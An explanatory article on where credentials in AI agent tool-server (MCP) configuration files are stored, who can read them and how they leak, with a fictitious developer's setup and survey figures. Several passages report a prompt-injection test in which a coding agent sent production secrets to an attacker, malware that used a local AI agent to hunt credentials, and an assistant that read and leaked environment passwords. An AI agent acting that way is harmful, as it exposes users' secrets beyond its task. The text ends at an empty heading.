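# Credentials and Privileges in the Configuration of AI Agent Tool Servers

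## What is a tool server, and what does its configuration file contain?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as reading a file or querying a database. The model only produces text, so it relies on tools to carry out these actions. A tool is a function with a name, a description and a list of arguments, which the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it. A tool server is a separate program that offers a set of tools. One server might give access to a company's issue tracker, and another to the files on a laptop.

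Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Once somebody writes an MCP server for a service, any compatible AI application can use it, so the developers of each application don't have to write their own code for every outside service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries, a fourfold increase within the year. Downloads measure use only loosely, since automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly, but no competing protocol has comparable reach.

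To use a tool server, an AI application needs either the command that starts the server or the web address where it runs, and usually a key to the service behind it. Users supply all of this in a short configuration file, so the same few lines can hold a credential and start a program on the user's machine. Most of the security problems in this area come from either the stored credential or the ability to start a program.

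### Hosts and servers, local and remote

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses "host" for the application that runs the agent and connects to the servers. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the code editors Cursor and VS Code are all hosts. Inside the host, a separate component called a client maintains the connection to each server, so a host with five servers has five clients.

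A local server is a process that the host starts on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specification says that the host writes messages to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, which are text channels that an operating system gives every program. Each message is a single line of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and is sent without using a network. A remote server runs somewhere else, and the host reaches it over HTTP at a web address. For example, the monitoring company Sentry runs an MCP server on its own platform. A remote server typically serves many clients, and a local server just one.

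"Local" describes only where the server runs. A local server for an issue tracker still needs a key to call the tracker's web service over the internet, so the user's machine runs the server's code and holds the key. A remote server runs on somebody else's computer, and the host needs only the server's address and some proof of who the user is.

### The fields of an entry

Suppose Dana, a developer at an online shop, wants an agent that can read bug reports, look up orders and edit code. Dana follows three sets of installation instructions and ends up with the following file, `.mcp.json`, in the root folder of the shop's code repository. Every name, address and secret in it is fictitious.

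```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/issue-tracker-server"],
      "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "EXAMPLE-TRACKER-TOKEN" }
    },
    "database": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/postgres-server",
        "postgresql://admin:EXAMPLE-PASSWORD@db.shop.example:5432/shop"]
    },
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "/home/dana"]
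    }
  }
}
```

Each entry starts with a name that Dana chooses. `command` is the program the host will run, and `args` lists the arguments the host passes to it, much as if Dana had typed the line in a terminal. Together they form the launch command. All three entries use `npx`, a utility for the JavaScript runtime Node.js that downloads a package if the machine has no copy yet and then runs it. The `-y` flag confirms the installation in advance, so no prompt appears. `env` holds environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts.

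The meaning of the remaining arguments depends on the server. In the file server's entry, they are the directories that the server may use, according to the Model Context Protocol tutorial on local servers. In Dana's database entry, the last argument is a connection string containing a user name, a password and an address. The host passes both along without interpreting them. Nothing in these three fields marks a value as a secret or as a grant of access, so a reader has to know each server to identify them.

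All three entries are badly set up:

- **Issue tracker:** the token stands in the file in plain text, so whoever reads the file can act on the tracker as Dana.
- **Database:** the connection string logs in as an administrator, although looking up orders takes no more than read access to a few tables.
- **Files:** the server covers Dana's whole home directory, private keys and other programs' saved credentials included, when the agent needs one project folder.

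The servers work anyway, so Dana has no reason to change anything. The database entry also resembles official examples. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, the reference manual for Claude Code's server settings, has a PostgreSQL example with the complete connection string, including the password, in the launch arguments. Anthropic also advises using a read-only database user with this example, but Dana skipped that step.

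An entry for a remote server has no launch command. It looks like this:

```json
"issues-remote": {
  "type": "http",
  "url": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer EXAMPLE-TRACKER-TOKEN" }
}
```

`url` is the server's address, and `headers` are extra lines that the host adds to its web requests, most often an `Authorization` line with a token. A secret in `headers` is as exposed as one in `env`. Some remote servers instead support OAuth, a standard in which the user signs in through a browser and the host receives a limited token. The entry then needs no `headers`.

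Configuration details differ between hosts. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* names the outer object `servers` instead of `mcpServers`. It adds fields for a working directory, a separate file of environment variables, and a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits what the server can reach. Claude Code treats any entry without a `type` as a local server, so it skips an entry that has a `url` but no `type` and reports an error.

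### From the file to a list of tools

When Dana starts a session in the project folder, Claude Code reads `.mcp.json`. Anthropic's quickstart guide notes that it reads the file only then, so later edits have no effect until Dana restarts the session. Because the project file may have come from someone else, Claude Code asks for consent before using the servers it lists. If Dana approves, Claude Code replaces any environment variable references, written as `${NAME}`, with their current values. It then runs the three launch commands, each of which starts a new process.

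Those processes run under Dana's user account. According to the Model Context Protocol tutorial, the file server can therefore perform any file operation that Dana could perform by hand. The server's own code has to enforce the directory limit in `args`, because the operating system would let the process reach files outside that directory. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for access that a process has merely because of the account it runs under. The issue-tracker server has it too. It needs one web service and no files, but unless something confines the process, it can also open Dana's documents.

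Each process also receives environment variables. On most systems, a new process inherits by default every variable of the program that started it, and on a developer's machine those may include keys for cloud services. Model Context Protocol (MCP) hosts are supposed to be stricter. According to the MCP documentation, local servers inherit only a limited subset, which varies by platform, and the `env` field supplies anything else. The official MCP library for Python builds this subset from a fixed list of variables considered safe to inherit, and the MCP library for TypeScript has a similar list.

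These lists are only defaults. The TypeScript library uses its list only when the application has not specified its own environment, and a host with custom connection code may not have a list. In Dana's case, the issue-tracker process receives `TRACKER_TOKEN` but the database process does not, because `env` applies only to the entry that contains it.

At this point the server's code is already running with its key, but the host has not yet exchanged any messages with it. The host can now send a `server/discover` request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the revision of 28 July 2026 introduced this request and removed an older opening exchange, `initialize`. A host that supports both should try `server/discover` first and fall back to `initialize` if the server returns an unfamiliar error or doesn't reply.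 The old exchange is still common because Claude Code uses it with local servers by default.

The most important request for the agent is `tools/list`. The server replies with each tool's name, description and a formal statement of the arguments it accepts. Dana's database server might offer a `run_query` tool that takes one piece of SQL. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. When the model selects a tool, the host sends the server a `tools/call` request with the arguments, the server uses its key to do the work, and the result goes back into the conversation.

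The token goes from the configuration file to the server process and need not pass through the model, which receives tool descriptions and results. When the session ends, the host closes the server's input, waits for the server to exit, and forcibly terminates it if it does not.

This order of events limits what a consent prompt can achieve. The host must run a local server's launch command to get the tool list from the server, so Dana has to approve the command before seeing what the program offers. If the command is malicious, it can do harm before the first protocol message. For a remote server, the host starts no process and only sends requests, with the headers attached, to the address in `url`.

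### Where the file lives, and where approvals live

Hosts read server lists from two kinds of place. A user-level file sits in the user's home directory or profile and applies to that person alone. A project-level file sits inside the code repository, and everyone who copies the repository receives it. The documentation of Claude Code and VS Code gives these locations:

| Host | User-level file | Project-level file |
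|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json` | `.mcp.json` |
| VS Code | `mcp.json` in the user profile | `.vscode/mcp.json` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | `.cursor/mcp.json` |
| GitHub Copilot | `~/.copilot/mcp-config.json` | `.mcp.json` |
| Claude Desktop (macOS) | `~/Library/Application Support/Claude/claude_desktop_config.json` | none |

By default, Claude Code saves a new server at local scope. The server loads only in the current project, but its entry is stored in the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends this scope for servers whose credentials should stay out of version control, the system that records and shares a project's files. If the same server name appears in several places, the local-scope entry overrides the project's entry, which overrides the one for all projects. Claude Code uses the entire overriding entry and does not merge fields from the others.

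Dana wrote `.mcp.json` by hand in the repository, where a routine commit will include it. Moving the entries to the home directory would keep them away from colleagues, but the secrets would still be in an ordinary file, and according to VS Code, "a personal configuration file is not a secret store."

The server list is also separate from the record of what the user has approved. In Claude Code, `.mcp.json` defines a project's servers, but settings such as `enabledMcpjsonServers` and `disabledMcpjsonServers`, which are stored in other files, determine which of them the host accepts or rejects. VS Code also keeps separate track of whether a server has access to an outside service, whether the user trusts it enough to start it, and whether the user has approved a particular tool call. Someone who inspects only `.mcp.json` cannot tell which servers will start without a prompt or which tools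 the model may use without one.

Plain files are by far the most common way to store a server list. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source host applications on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The researchers ran 46 search queries, discarded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to pick out the host applications among nearly 7,000 candidates. A second model then classified each application using categories the researchers had worked out by hand on a sample of 50. When they checked 30 random applications, the model's definite answers were right 96.5% of the time.

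Of the 1,687 applications whose storage method is known, 85.2% keep the server list in a file and 23.5% use a database, with some using both. Only 30.7% of the applications with a file call it `mcp.json`, and another 12.8% call it `mcp_servers.json`. A scanner that looked only for `mcp.json` would miss the server lists of more than two thirds of these applications, along with any keys inside. JavaScript projects, by contrast, all declare their dependencies in `package.json`, so a scanner can find them immediately.

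Majeed and colleagues also looked for controls that apply after start-up. They found that 77.2% of applications let the user switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% wait for approval before a tool runs, and 20.0% do neither. All these figures describe open-source code, and commercial hosts may differ. Each application counts once, however many people use it, so the percentages are a better guide to developers' habits than to a typical user's protection.

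### Why local servers take their keys from the environment

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) encourages local servers to take credentials from environment variables. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, part of the July 2026 revision, recommends its OAuth procedure only for connections over HTTP. It states that servers on standard input and output "SHOULD NOT follow this specification, and instead retrieve credentials from the environment." In technical standards, "should not" is a strong recommendation that allows justified exceptions. The July revision changed how a connection opens but kept this sentence exactly as it was in the March 2025 version.

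The rule fits how the two connections work. MCP's OAuth procedure begins when a server rejects a web request with status code 401 and a header that points to where the user can sign in. Messages over standard input and output have neither status codes nor headers. The host also starts the local server, so it can pass the server a key at startup without any further exchange.

Dana's issue-tracker entry follows the rule because the server reads its token from an environment variable. The database entry does not, because it puts the password in the launch arguments. But the rule covers only how the server gets the key from the environment. The host and the user decide how the key gets into the environment, and the quickest way is to write it in the configuration file. In Anthropic's example for the online database Airtable, the user types the API key into the command that adds the server, and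 Claude Code saves the key with the rest of the entry.

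## Who on the machine can read the credentials?

Dana typed the tracker token and the database password into `.mcp.json`, but a single working session creates more copies of them. Claude Code passes the token to the issue-tracker process as an environment variable and the password to the database process as a launch argument. If the agent opens the configuration file, both secrets end up in the session transcript on disk. Backup software may also copy the whole folder to a cloud account overnight.

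Operating systems mostly use the user account to decide who may read a file or inspect a process. A colleague with a separate login on the same machine therefore faces barriers that a program running as Dana does not. The table shows the usual situation on Linux, where an administrator can read every entry.

| Where the credential is | Another user account | Programs under Dana's account | Backup software | The model |
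|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.mcp.json` or `.env`, mode 0644 | Yes, if the enclosing folders are open | Yes | Yes | If the agent opens the file |
| The same file, mode 0600 | No | Yes | Yes | If the agent opens the file |
| Launch arguments | Yes, while the server runs | Yes | No | If the agent lists processes |
| The server's environment | No | Yes | No | If the agent inspects the process |
| Session transcript | Depends on the file mode | Yes | Yes | It has already received the text |

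### File modes and other accounts

The mode in the first two rows is a number that Linux and macOS attach to every file. Its last three digits set what the owner, the owner's group and everybody else may do, and each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Mode 0644 lets everyone read the file but only the owner write to it. Mode 0600 lets only the owner read or write it.

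A program that creates a file requests a mode. The system then clears whatever bits appear in the user's umask, a setting that limits the permissions of new files. The file-writing function in Node.js, `writeFileSync`, requests 0666 unless the programmer specifies something else, with these results:

```
requested 0666, umask 022  ->  0644   owner writes, everyone reads
requested 0666, umask 002  ->  0664   owner and group write, everyone reads
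requested 0666, umask 077  ->  0600   owner only
```

A umask of 022 is a common default, so a developer who never thinks about permissions usually produces a file that everyone can read.

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2025, documents several such files. On macOS, Claude Desktop's configuration file had mode 0644. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that every account could read. A community-written server for the design tool Figma let users set their token through a tool call, which exposed it in the conversation, and then saved it with `writeFileSync` and the default mode, which exposed it on disk as well.

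Trail of Bits concluded that any user on the system could read the Claude Desktop file, but this also depends on the folders that contain it. An account can open a file only if it has permission to pass through every folder above it, and the Claude Desktop file is in the `Library` folder, which macOS closes to other ordinary accounts by default. Cursor's logs were outside that folder, in `~/.cursor`. A closed folder can protect a 0644 file, but it doesn't protect a copy that someone puts on a shared drive.

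A year later, Claude Desktop's configuration file was still plain text and "often 0644", according to Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a security vendor's survey of 14 AI tools. The survey also reports that Cursor's logs are world-readable, but it includes no new file listing, so this may repeat the older finding. Its Windsurf entry doesn't mention logs. A corrected version of the Figma server would not necessarily fix old installations, because overwriting an existing file normally leaves its permissions unchanged.

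Hosts protect credentials they obtain themselves more strictly. According to Anthropic's *Authentication* page, Claude Code stores its logins in the encrypted Keychain on macOS and in a file with mode 0600 on Linux. On Windows, the file inherits the access controls of the user's profile. SecretSpec, which makes secret-management software, checked version 2.1.257 on Linux and reports in *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* that the same 0600 file held the tokens for remote tool servers unencrypted. NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw also relies on permissions alone. According to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026), it uses a plain-text file with mode 0600 inside a folder with mode 0700.

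Netwrix found an exception in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. By default, it presents files on the Windows drive with mode 0777, so other accounts inside the Linux environment can read credential files that Windows would keep private. This matters mainly where several people share that environment or an attacker has compromised a container with access to the drive.

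None of these precautions apply to Dana's `.mcp.json`. Dana created it in a text editor under a umask of 022, so its mode is 0644.

Trail of Bits also described an attack that needs write access to the file. The attacker replaces the saved Figma token with a token for the attacker's own account. The server keeps working, but it saves the victim's new designs to the attacker's account. If the token were for a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, the victim might deposit money into the attacker's account. The attacker never learns the victim's token, and the victim's own account shows no unfamiliar login.

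Under the common umask, other users cannot make this swap, because mode 0644 gives them no write access. They could make it if the file had mode 0664 and they belonged to its group, or if a umask of 000 left the file at 0666. A program running as the victim can always write to the file. It could also steal the real token, so the main advantage of a swap is that it is harder to notice.

### Launch arguments and environment variables

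File permissions cannot keep Dana's database password private, because the connection string that contains it is passed to the server as a launch argument. On Linux, any account can list the running processes with their full launch arguments unless an administrator has turned on the option to hide other users' processes. The password stays visible for as long as the server runs, which may be the whole working day. Company security software often records the command line of every new process too, which puts another copy of the password in a central log that Dana has never seen.

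Environment variables are more private than command-line arguments because Linux shows a process's environment only to the account that runs it and to administrators. Moving the password from `args` to `env` would therefore remove it from colleagues' process lists. It would still be in the configuration file, and helper programs that the server starts would normally receive it even if they have no use for it.

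### Programs that run as the user

A program that runs under Dana's own account can read the credentials, whether they are in a file with mode 0600 or in a private environment. Malware usually runs under the user's account because it tends to arrive inside something the user installs, and it needs no administrator rights to read the user's files. Configuration files for AI tools are easy targets because they have the same path on every machine.

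Credential-stealing malware already searches lists of such paths. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes one example, Mini Shai-Hulud, which looks for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths. Another attack, s1ngularity, reached developers through a poisoned software package. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, its script scanned for `.env` files, private keys and cloud credentials. It also checked for an AI coding agent on the machine and, if it found one, used it to run the search.

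Dana's tool servers run under the same account, so they have the same access. The database server doesn't receive `TRACKER_TOKEN`, but it can read the token in `.mcp.json` and, on Linux, usually in the other process's environment too. Separate `env` blocks prevent accidents, such as one server printing another's key in an error message, but they don't stop a malicious server. Netwrix makes a similar point about VS Code extensions, which run without a sandbox and can obtain the key that decrypts other extensions' secrets.

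Security companies and software makers disagree about whether a host should defend against programs already running as the user. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* describes one such dispute, between the security company Silverfort and Anthropic. Silverfort reported that Claude Code omits a re-authentication prompt that Claude Desktop shows for the same kind of secret on the same operating system. Anthropic closed the report as informative within 19 minutes. Silverfort itself called the problem a design flaw, not a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be running code as the user.

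Silverfort's argument is strong for malware that runs once, takes what it can and exits, because an unexpected approval prompt would stop it. But malware that stays on the machine could wait until the user approves a prompt for a legitimate reason, or take the secret from the running process.

Backup software reads files with the user's or the system's permissions and sends them elsewhere. Trail of Bits warns that this exposes configuration files to the storage provider, and to other customers if the provider misconfigures its storage. Backups also keep old versions. After Dana deletes the tracker token from `.mcp.json`, last month's copy still contains it, and only revoking the token makes that copy harmless.

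OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, part of the documentation of an open-source AI agent, recommends full-disk encryption and, on shared machines, a dedicated user account for the agent. Encryption protects the files if the laptop is stolen while switched off, but once Dana logs in, programs can read them as if they were unencrypted. A dedicated account helps limit what running programs can read, because the operating system then treats the agent and its servers as a different user from Dana.

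### Is a `.env` file any safer?

Many installation guides advise against writing keys into the JSON file and suggest a `.env` file, a plain list of names and values that a program loads when it starts. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, examined the source code, documentation and usage patterns of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 of them, or 48%, recommend a `.env` file. The alternative, they write, is to put the credentials in the plain-text JSON configuration. They consider neither method secure, because both gather several secrets in one file.

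They are right that the two are equally weak against readers on the machine. If Dana moved both secrets into a `.env` file in the same folder, that file would have the same owner and, under the same umask, the same mode. Backup software would still copy it with everything else. Malware might find it sooner, because `.env` is a standard name that thieves search for.

Both methods fail mainly because of who can read the files, and a file with just one secret has the same readers as a file with several. Keeping secrets together makes a theft more damaging, but a `.env` file doesn't require that, since Dana could keep a separate one for each server.

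A `.env` file is less likely than `.mcp.json` to leave the machine through a repository, because developers routinely exclude `.env` from version control, whereas `.mcp.json` is meant to be shared. But a server that loads a `.env` file shared with other servers receives every key in it, while an `env` block in the JSON file supplies only the keys for that server's entry. With the shared `.env` file, a faulty server that logs its whole environment would leak all of Dana's keys instead of one.

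Oliveira and Fiser's 48% figure is the share of servers that recommend using a `.env` file, but Netwrix cites it as the share that recommend plain-text storage and later concludes that almost half of MCP servers store credentials that way. The JSON file is also plain text, so the share of servers whose instructions lead to plain-text storage could be much higher than 48%. The figure also doesn't measure how many users follow the instructions.

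### Servers that write keys to their own logs

A server can also expose a key after receiving it safely. Developers often add lines of code that print a program's internal values while they debug it, and some of these lines stay in the published version. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, used their tool MCPPrivacyDetector to search the code of 10,655 servers for such leaks.

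The tool uses static analysis, which examines source code without running it. It first uses CodeQL to turn the code into a searchable database, so that the same queries work on Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and Go. Six rules then flag suspicious code, such as a variable named `api_key` inside a logging command. A filter discards harmless matches, such as `tokens_used`, which counts units of text. Finally, the tool traces whether a sensitive value can travel through assignments, function calls and object fields to a place where someone could observe it.

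Yan and colleagues found leakage risks in 1,317 servers, 12.4% of the total. The rate was highest for Java, at 19.1%, followed by Python at 15.4%, and it exceeded 10% in every language. A single server can break several rules:

| What the rule detects | Servers |
|---|---|
| A secret in a print or logging command | 1,110 |
| Personal data in a print or logging command | 628 |
| A secret written as a fixed value in the code | 293 |
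| A secret that flows into a web request, tool result or other external output | 43 |
| Reading a sensitive file, such as `.env` or `mcp.json` | 18 |
| Contents of a sensitive file that flow to an external output | 10 |

Yan and colleagues' counts suggest that MCP servers leak secrets more often through ordinary logging than into the model's context. Of all servers, 10.4% had code that prints or logs a secret. At most 53 servers, about half a percent, triggered either of the two rules for external outputs, and those rules cover web requests as well as tool results. Yan and colleagues still present leakage into the model's context as the distinctive danger of MCP, because the host forwards whatever a tool returns.

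One of the cases cited as a leak isn't convincing. The server puts its key for the Brave search service in a web request header, which is how a program normally identifies itself to such a service. Removing every case of this type would barely lower the total, because the rule accounts for few servers.

The researchers manually checked 200 of the flagged servers and confirmed 192, so the tool's positive findings are mostly sound. They also report no false negatives, but they sampled only flagged servers, so they cannot tell how many leaks the tool missed. Some confirmed leaks may rarely occur. In one case study, a server writes its full authorization header to the log, but only when debug logging is on.

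Who can read such a log depends on where it is stored. A file on Dana's disk has the readers described above, while a company's central logging system may be open to an entire operations team. A local server uses standard output to send messages to the host application, so a stray command that prints the key also sends it to the host, which may log it as a malformed message.

### The model and the transcript

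A key normally reaches its server without passing through the model, but an agent that can read files or run commands can still obtain it. Dana's file server has access to the whole home directory, and Claude Code has its own tools for opening files. Once a tool returns the contents of `.mcp.json`, the secrets in it become part of the conversation and go to the company that runs the model.

Coding agents can send secrets to model providers during routine work. In a small personal benchmark, Roleke planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded everything the agents sent to the providers. When asked to look around the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. That prompt practically invites an agent to open configuration files, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in other tasks, but a new team member might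 well make the same request.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the machine's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. The assistant also admitted to exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system by reading entire configuration files across 10 sessions.

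The report comes from NordLayer, a security company that sells AI Scout, a product that lets employers monitor AI tools, prompts and agents (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*). The company therefore benefits from such stories. An assistant's confession is also weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of events that never happened. But the basic mechanism is simple. One short command prints every variable in a shell, and the agent's shell inherits the variables of the session in which the user started the agent, unless the host filters them. The short list of variables that MCP libraries pass to local servers doesn't help here, because the agent runs such commands through the host, not through a tool server.

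An attacker can also trick an agent into reading credentials. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, describes a test by the security company Adversa AI in which GitHub's command-line agent, running in a mode that carries out steps without asking, visited a web page with hidden instructions. Within 28 seconds, the contents of `.env.prod`, a file with production secrets, reached the attacker's server. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refused, so the risk depended on the model. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests agents by attacking them, lists secrets exposed to the agent in plain text among the four failures it typically saw in exploitable agents.

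Dana has little control over a secret once it reaches a model provider. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and credentials to widely used AI services. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the cloud credentials. Dragos reports evidence of compromised providers and of unauthorized access by companies that resell model capacity.

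A copy also stays on Dana's machine. Claude Code writes everything that passes through a tool to a transcript, including file contents and command output. Anthropic states that these transcripts are unencrypted and that "OS file permissions are the only protection." If the agent reads a `.env` file with mode 0600, the secrets are then also stored in a different folder, and tightening the original file's permissions doesn't protect that copy. Claude Code also saves "Don't Ask Again" answers in a local settings file, and InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found secrets in such files.

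By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. Users can shorten this to one day, switch transcripts off or forbid the agent to read credential files. Some prefer to keep everything. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of session logs, published a setting that postpones deletion for 274 years. Sessions started or last continued in Claude Desktop have no age limit unless someone sets one. Memory snapshots, which users can create to diagnose faults, contain the full conversation and any credentials the process held at the time. Neither the automatic cleanup nor Claude Code's purge command removes them, so users have to delete them by hand.

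## How do credentials from these files become public?

So far, every copy of Dana's secrets is on the laptop or with a company that handles its data. A credential becomes public when strangers can download a file containing it. This usually happens because a developer commits the file to a public code repository or publishes a software package built from the folder that contains it.

### Commits and packages

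Git, the version control system behind GitHub, records a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of all the files that Git tracks. The usual command for preparing a commit, `git add .`, includes every new file under the current folder unless an ignore rule excludes it. Teams are supposed to share `.mcp.json`, so normally no rule excludes it. Once Dana pushes the commit to a public repository, anyone can read the tracker token and the database password. If the repository is private, only colleagues can read them, but if the shop later publishes the code, the old commits become public too.

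Suppose Dana notices the mistake and deletes the file. The history, newest first, then looks like this:

```
c3  Remove agent configuration   .mcp.json absent
b2  Add order lookup             .mcp.json present, with both secrets
a1  Add agent configuration      .mcp.json present, with both secrets
```

Deleting the file only adds commit `c3`. Visitors to the project page no longer see the file, but everyone who copies the repository still receives `a1` and `b2` and can print the old contents with one Git command. Dana could rewrite the history to remove the file from every commit in Dana's copy and the one on the server, but other people's clones and forks (copies of the repository under other GitHub accounts) would keep the old commits.

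The second route is a package registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. When a developer runs `npm publish`, npm packs the project folder into an archive and uploads it. The developer can list files to exclude in `.npmignore` or files to include in `package.json`. If there is no `.npmignore`, npm uses the project's `.gitignore`. It doesn't read the ignore list in the developer's personal Git settings, so a file that Git skips on the developer's machine can still end up in the package.

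Published packages are also hard to withdraw. Lakera, an AI security company, calls them permanent and notes that marking a version as deprecated doesn't delete it or affect cached copies. npm lets authors remove a very recent release under some conditions, but anyone who has downloaded the package keeps their copy.

### How many MCP secrets are on GitHub?

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public GitHub and publishes the totals every year. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. In MCP-related configuration files, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid.

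GitGuardian puts much of the blame on documentation. Popular setup guides for MCP servers often tell users to put keys directly into configuration files, launch arguments or connection strings, as Dana's guide did.

The 24,008 secrets are less than a thousandth of the year's new secrets on GitHub. Keys for AI services are a much larger group, with 1,275,105 leaked in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret are for AI services.

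The 2,117 valid secrets are probably a minimum. A scanner can test a key for a public web service by sending a harmless request, but it can't test a password for a database behind a company firewall. GitGuardian warns that companies that prioritize only secrets confirmed as valid miss 46% of the critical ones. Some of the other 21,891 secrets may still work, while others may be expired keys or realistic placeholders.

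Dana also can't use the count to estimate how likely a configuration file is to leak. For that, GitGuardian would have to know how many MCP configurations exist, including those that never leave a laptop, and how many of them contain a secret. The number of unique secrets isn't the number of files or people either, since one file may contain five keys and one key may appear in fifty repositories. The total also depends on which files GitGuardian recognized as MCP-related, because hosts store their server lists under many names.

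The count also excludes private code. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. About 28% of the incidents it handles begin outside repositories, in places like Slack and the issue tracker Jira. Someone who asks a colleague why a server won't start may well paste the whole configuration into the message.

Commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks, because people who use coding agents may work more often on projects that need many API keys. GitGuardian also stresses that developers still decide what to accept and push.

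### Keys inside approved commands

A secret can also reach a repository through the file in which a host records the user's approvals. Suppose Dana asks Claude Code why an order is missing. The agent has read the connection string, so it proposes a database command with the password written into it. Claude Code asks for permission, and Dana chooses "Yes, and don't ask again." The file `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder may then look like this:

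```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm run:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=EXAMPLE-PASSWORD psql -h db.shop.example -U admin shop)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule is a pattern that covers a family of commands. The second is the exact command that Dana approved, including the password. The exact command is the safer permission, because a pattern covering all `psql` commands would let the agent run any query on any database it could reach. But saving the exact command also saves every secret in it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, recommends approving patterns instead, which keeps passwords out of the file but gives the agent much more freedom with a powerful program like `psql`.

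Lakera measured how often these files end up in npm packages. Its researchers wrote a program that followed npm's feed of new and updated packages, downloaded each one and extracted the settings file if there was one. Of roughly 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file. The researchers found credentials in 33 of those files, spread across 30 packages. These included tokens for publishing to npm, GitHub access tokens, keys for Telegram bots and one complete npm login with user name, password and email address.

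An npm publishing token is especially dangerous because whoever finds it may be able to release a new version of the victim's package to everyone who installs it. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the credentials live, but Lakera doesn't report testing them. Lakera's list includes test passwords for local development accounts, which would be little use to an outsider. Lakera also searched only for the approvals file, so its figures leave out any `.mcp.json` files in the same packages.

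### Apiiro's totals

The security company Apiiro ran a much larger search of public GitHub in the first three days of November 2026. Press reports give different totals. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, while InfoQ reports 1,122 secrets in the approvals files and 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to 2,282.

The difference comes from confusing files with secrets. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the study, Apiiro found 1,122 files containing 1,379 secrets. Adding InfoQ's 1,160 to 1,379 gives 2,539.

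| Where Apiiro found them | Extent | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,122 of 104,185 files | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared `settings.json`, agent transcripts and other places | includes 298 shared settings files | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The 426 in the third row is the total minus the first two rows. The second row covers 509 repositories where a secret had been deleted from the current file but anyone could still read it in the history.

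Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared together with the address of a public host. It didn't try to log in with any of them, so it doesn't know how many worked. One company it notified confirmed that its key was live. Database passwords were the largest group, with 379, followed by 122 service keys and 103 account tokens for the database platform Supabase. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro sells security products, which gives it a reason to present the problem as serious, but its definition of a real secret is fairly strict.

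About 1.1% of the public files contained a secret, compared with 7.7% of the files in Lakera's packages. Apiiro's stricter definition of a secret probably accounts for part of the gap, since it would exclude many of the local test passwords that Lakera counted. The samples also differ, and Lakera's rate is based on only 33 files. Neither percentage measures a typical user's risk of a leak, because both studies looked only at files that were already public.

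The risk rises as approvals accumulate. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. So someone who has approved commands this way every day for months is much more likely to have a password in the file than someone who has just installed the program.

### How a local file ends up in a repository

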